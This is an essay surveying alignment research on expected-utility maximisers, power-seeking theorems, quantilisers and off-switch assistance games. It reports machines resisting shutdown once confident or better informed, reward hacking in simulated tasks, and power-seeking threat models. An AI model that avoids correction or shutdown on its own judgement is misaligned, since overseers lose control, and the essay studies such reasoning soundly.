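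A capable system may have little reason to protect itself against a money pump, even where one exists. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many vote by simple majority, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three board members rank plans X, Y and Z from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards survive this, presumably because few people are in a position to exploit it. An exploiter would have to know about the circular preferences, want to use them and control the things the board wants. Lying is usually an easier way to cheat people, and it works on expected-utility maximisers too.

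Protecting a system against money pumps also takes effort that developers could put into making it better at its job, and calculating expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world takes an impossible amount of computation. Bales concludes that the threat of money pumps will push AI towards maximising expected utility, but perhaps not very far, and mostly in situations where somebody might exploit the system. This conclusion seems right, and it is much weaker than the original argument needs. It doesn't make maximisers unlikely, though, because developers might build one for other reasons.

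### Harmless utility functions

The claim about prediction matters most for the paperclip story. Practically any behaviour fits some utility function chosen afterwards, so even the machine with the fruit and vegetables may have been maximising one. Perhaps its utility function favoured a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, and made each worth a penny. That function would be perfectly consistent, and the machine would have spent its threepence on things the function valued.

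We therefore can't predict what a utility maximiser will do until we know what its utility function depends on. The paperclip maximiser's function depends on how much of something the universe contains, so more matter always helps. A utility function can instead depend on what the machine does, how it does it, or what happens in one small part of the world. A chess program can beat any human while scoring only the positions in its current game and considering only legal moves. Such a program gains nothing by threatening its opponent or buying a second computer. A program that scored a point for every game it ever won, anywhere, could raise its score by doing either.

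A trading program could get a utility of 1 for making the most profitable trade if that trade is legal, or for making no trade if it isn't, and a utility of 0 for anything else. The program would maximise expected utility without aiming to own the stock exchange. Its makers would still have to define "legal", and they would get much slower feedback on legality than on profit, because a court may take years to rule on a trade.

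These examples refute the claim that maximising expected utility is dangerous in itself. They don't show whether companies will settle for machines with such narrow objectives, or whether training will reliably produce them.

### What do power-seeking theorems prove?

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that machines with many different goals would seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

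- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Agents with those goals would probably seek power.
- They would seek so much power that they permanently disempowered humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if nobody ever found out.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of regions. A machine moves resources between them to maximise the sum of their utilities. If its utility doesn't depend on what happens in a region, it will strip that region of any resources that would add utility elsewhere. It will also strip a region that does affect its utility if the gain elsewhere is larger than the loss there. For example, if a unit of energy adds 1 to the total when used where humans live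 and 3 when used in another region, moving it out raises the total by 2.

Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region a higher weight. At a weight of 5, the machine would move energy into that region. This is a fair criticism of the theorem, which takes the weights as given and doesn't show that designers would choose bad ones. But a high weight isn't enough to make people safe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that their machine reshapes any region it has preferences about, so the people who live there are safe only if it also has the right preferences.

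Alex Turner and colleagues later proved (2021) that most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes favour keeping more options open. Suppose a machine can either shut down or enter a room with two corners and stay in either one. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three final states in six different orders. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of them, so in the other four a machine that maximises its long-run reward should stay on. If the room had 99 corners, shutdown would be best in only 1% of orders.

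Thorstad tests this way of counting by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the machine can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, Dreamland contains the best state in 80% of orders. By the same reasoning, most machines would choose to count sheep forever. Either this conclusion is absurd and counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, or it is true and engineers can prevent the danger by offering machines a Dreamland.

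Thorstad also compares the theorem to an argument about a person who meets an old lady and could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but that doesn't show what a decent person will do. Developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling either. The theorems are still useful as a warning that a machine needs some particular reason to accept being switched off, but counting possible reward functions can't show how often training supplies that reason.

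### A goal with a limit

The simplest way to restrain a paperclip maximiser is to give it a limited target. Suppose its utility is 1 if it makes at least 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise. This removes any reason to make more, but the machine can still increase its expected utility by becoming more certain that it has made enough. If it has counted the clips and is 99.9% sure, a recount that makes it 99.99% sure adds 0.0009, and another might add 0.00009.

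Bostrom has pointed out that a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips might never stop checking whether it had miscounted. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that this problem is probably easy to avoid. Designers could round the probability of success, or give the machine a small penalty for further actions or resource use. If the probability is rounded to two decimal places, 99.9% becomes 1.00 and a recount adds nothing. With a penalty of 0.0005 per recount, the machine would recount once and then stop.

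Rounding the score makes the machine indifferent between stopping and converting a steelworks into counting equipment, because both plans score 1.00. A penalty for actions or resource use makes stopping score higher, but somebody has to define what counts as an action or a resource, and the machine may find something harmful that the definition leaves out.

A cap does make other safeguards much easier to apply, however. Suppose that making 100 clips has a utility of 1, and that running the factory normally has a 99% chance of achieving this. Seizing the power grid could then add at most 0.01 to the machine's expected utility, so a penalty of 0.02 is enough to deter it. If the objective were instead to make as many clips as possible, and the grid would let the machine make a billion, the penalty would have to be worth nearly a billion clips. A deadline can also reduce the incentive to seize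 power. A machine whose objective counts only clips made in the next hour gains nothing from a ten-year plan to take over the world, but a deadline that short also rules out long tasks such as curing cancer.

A designer could also tell the machine to accept any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best, an approach researchers call satisficing. But a satisficer asked to make 100 paperclips might still choose to build a more powerful machine that maximises paperclips, because that plan is very likely to produce at least 100.

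### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, proposed a design that would be unlikely to choose such a plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design, called a "quantiliser". It starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01), in proportion to their original probabilities. Building a maximiser would be a bizarre thing for a person to do, so it starts with a very low probability.

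No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If D(a) is the original probability of action a, and c(a) is the harm it does, then

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) · c(a)

If ordinary actions have an expected harm of 0.0001, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 0.01.

Suppose there are a million equally likely plans, and 100 of them are disasters. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. A maximiser is certain to cause a disaster if one has the highest score. A quantiliser picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring plans, so even if its utility function ranks all 100 disasters among them, the chance of disaster is 1%. The designers don't need to know which plans are disasters, or why they score so highly, for this limit to hold.

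The same limit applies to good actions. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. Designers can lower q to one in a million, but the limit on harm then rises to 100, far above the harm of a guaranteed disaster in this example. Quantilisers are therefore more attractive for tasks that people can already do reasonably well than for the tasks that make people want superintelligence.

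The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. If each decision carries a 1% risk, 100 independent decisions carry a 63% risk of at least one disaster, compared with about 1% for 100 ordinary actions. Quantilising each step of a plan separately is worse still. Ten steps with q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence 10²⁰ times as likely as it was under the original distribution, so the limit on harm becomes meaningless. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and that their safety depends on the choice of the original distribution.

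Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when quantilisation guarantees good results overall. It does so if the utility function omits mostly harms, or benefits of limited size. Suppose instead that half of all ordinary actions have an omitted benefit of 1,000 and the other half an omitted harm of 1,000. People who act normally break even on average, but if the harmful actions score higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses only those. When omitted benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only exact imitation of people comes with this guarantee.

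Carey also tried quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misspecified rewards. Programs that maximised the reward exploited the flawed reward in all three. One, rewarded for how far a robot leaned forward, made the robot fall over, and another trapped a pinball between two bumpers so that it bounced there indefinitely. The quantilisers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations and did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. However, a quantiliser clearly beat simple imitation only on the robot task, with q = 0.01, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, although Carey's abstract reports that quantilisation beat the alternatives on these tasks.

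Nobody has an established way to build a quantiliser at scale. In the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train one is an open problem. Best-of-N sampling, where a reward model picks one of a language model's answers, is a rough substitute. With 100 answers to pick from, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the language model alone, which is the same limit as for a quantiliser with q = 0.01. But this method starts from the language model's behaviour instead of a person's, and a coding agent may do damage during the 99 attempts that the reward model rejects.

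### How hard should it optimise?

Developers more often limit optimisation with the penalty described earlier, which keeps a model close to its starting point. Marklund and colleagues, who argued that a safe objective would need an enormous amount of information, also prove a more hopeful theorem about this method, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent maximises

λ × (expected score) − (distance from the base policy)

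where the base policy is a random choice among the best ways of behaving for someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's preferences. A higher λ means stronger optimisation.

The theorem shows that, however tight the limit on the information in the objective, there is some objective within that limit and some λ above zero for which the agent does better on average than the base policy. The theorem requires only that the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite, and that there is some chance the policies in the base differ in how good they really are.

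This is encouraging because even a poor description of what people want can be useful to an agent that doesn't follow it too far. But the theorem proves only that a suitable objective and λ exist, not how to find them. An example shows why finding λ is hard. Suppose that half the plans in the base are good, with a score of 1 and a true value of 0.6. One in 1,000 is a disaster, with a score of 2 and a true value of −1. The rest are mediocre, with a score of 0 and a true value of 0.4. The agent multiplies each plan's original probability by e^(λ × score), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

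| λ | Average true value if 1 plan in 1,000 is a disaster | Average true value if 1 plan in a billion is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 10 | −0.96 | 0.60 |

A λ of 10 is excellent if disasters are one in a billion but terrible if they are one in 1,000. The developers would have to know how common disasters are before choosing λ, but they would be optimising to find plans that nobody has examined. They can raise λ slowly and stop when results get worse, but this works only if they notice the harm in time and can undo it.

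Marklund and colleagues also note that weaker optimisation limits how useful an AI can be. They suggest letting the AI keep learning about people's preferences through feedback, questions and observation while it works, instead of fixing its objective at the start.

### A machine that doesn't know its goal

Stuart Russell has built a research programme on this idea. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes its basic model, now usually called an assistance game. In this model, a person and a machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are. The machine has to infer them from what the person does.

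In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives an example involving paperclips. Harriet values a paperclip at some amount between $0 and $1, and a staple at $1 minus that amount. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine watches her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 52 cents to Harriet and a staple 48 cents. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. But the machine would take this as a sign that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × $0.52, or $47.84. If she makes one of each, the machine makes 50 more of each, for a total of $51. She therefore makes one of each, and would make two paperclips only if they were worth more than about 55 cents each. Her choice is partly a way of signalling her preferences, and the machine does better by interpreting it that way than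 by treating it as an exact objective.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses the same idea to give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a machine has a plan that is worth either 10 or −10 to its owner, and it estimates a 60% chance that the plan is good. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner always knows which plans are good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. Letting the owner decide is worth 4 more than going ahead without asking, because the owner will switch the machine off only when the plan is bad.

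### When would it stop asking?

The machine defers only because the owner has information it lacks. It gains less from deferring as it becomes more confident, and if the owner sometimes makes mistakes, it may do better by ignoring the owner. The table compares the expected values of going ahead and of letting the owner decide.

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Goes ahead | Asks an owner who is always right | Asks an owner who is right 80% of the time |
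|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

With the fallible owner, the machine stops deferring once it is more than 80% sure, because it then rates its own judgement as more reliable than the owner's. Yudkowsky calls a general version of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, it has no further reason to let them correct it.

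The machine in the table acts on its confidence about what people want, whether or not that confidence is justified, so it may ignore correction it still needs. Suppose Harriet also cares about a river that the paperclip factory pollutes, but the machine's designers only allowed for preferences about paperclips and staples. However long the machine watches her, it can't learn that she cares about the river. It will become sure of the best explanation it has for her behaviour, and ignore her attempts to interrupt just when she most needs to. An assistance game can replace a precise objective with a wide range of possible ones, but its designers still have to include something close to the right one.

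A machine may also know things that its owner doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that such a machine will sometimes avoid being switched off even if its owner is perfectly rational. Suppose an owner sees a program deleting files and wants to switch it off, unaware that the files are spare copies. A program that shares the owner's goals may serve them better by not giving the owner the chance. The paper also shows that a limited ability to exchange messages can even make the machine defer less to its owner.

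### Can it read preferences from behaviour?

An assistance game also needs a theory of how people's preferences lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) shows how much depends on this theory. Suppose Harriet makes a staple. She may want staples and be good at getting what she wants. She may hate staples and always act against her own preferences. Or she may want nothing and make staples out of habit. All three explanations would fit her behaviour even if the machine watched her for her whole life.

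When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't work here, because absurd explanations like these are about as simple as any explanation can be. The truth about a real person, who has many preferences and makes characteristic mistakes, is probably more complicated. A machine therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from their behaviour alone, such as that they usually don't do the opposite of what they want.

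The task may still be possible, since people work out each other's preferences all the time using assumptions they mostly share. A machine trained on human writing may pick up many of these assumptions. But if it picks up a wrong one, more observation may not correct the mistake.

The method has begun to work beyond the very simple assistance games used in earlier research. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in the computer game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they had. The assistant planned ahead by predicting both the person's next actions and the rewards, and it did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. But every goal was an arrangement of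 blocks, so the designers knew in advance what kind of thing people might want. The experiment also didn't test whether the assistant would let somebody switch it off when it judged that it should stay on.

### More than one right answer

Assistance games assume there is a correct utility function for the machine to learn. Eckersley doubts there is one for decisions about large numbers of people, because moral principles that most of us accept can contradict each other. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, world A contains a billion people with a welfare of 100 each, world A+ contains the same people and another billion at 20, and world B contains two billion people at 70.

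Many people think that A+ is no worse than A, since it only adds lives worth living. They think B is better than A+, since it is more equal and has more total welfare. But they also think A is better than B, since everyone in A has a much better life. These judgements form a cycle, like the preferences that led to the money pump, so no utility function can satisfy all of them.

Eckersley therefore wants AI systems that make high-stakes decisions to be uncertain about their objectives. A system could have a partial ranking, which leaves some outcomes incomparable, or it could give each possible complete ranking a probability. Any complete ranking of the three worlds violates at least one of the three judgements, so in the second case the probabilities of violating each judgement must add up to at least 1. To be consistent, the system must therefore give at least one judgement a probability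 of 1/3 or more of being violated. With a circle of n judgements, the minimum is 1/n.

The system also needs a way to act when it is unsure. Eckersley suggests that it could take the action most likely to be best if that action is well ahead of the next, and otherwise ask for supervision. This is reasonable when somebody is available to answer, but a self-driving car can't ask for supervision during a skid. A supervisor who holds all three judgements may also give answers that form a cycle.

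Eckersley goes further and conjectures that uncertainty would make powerful machines less dangerous. On this view, a machine that is certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower everyone else, while an uncertain one will leave others alone unless they threaten a wide range of possible goals. Totalitarian movements have often been very sure of themselves, which lends the conjecture some support.

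However, a machine can be uncertain about its goal and still maximise. If it averages over the possible utility functions, it acts exactly as if it had a single one. Many goals also require the same resources, so a machine that is unsure whether to make paperclips or staples still has reason to acquire steel. In the off-switch game, uncertainty restrains the machine because its owner knows the right goal and will freely reveal it. If the machine could learn just as much by studying people it had already disempowered, uncertainty would give it no reason to leave them in charge.
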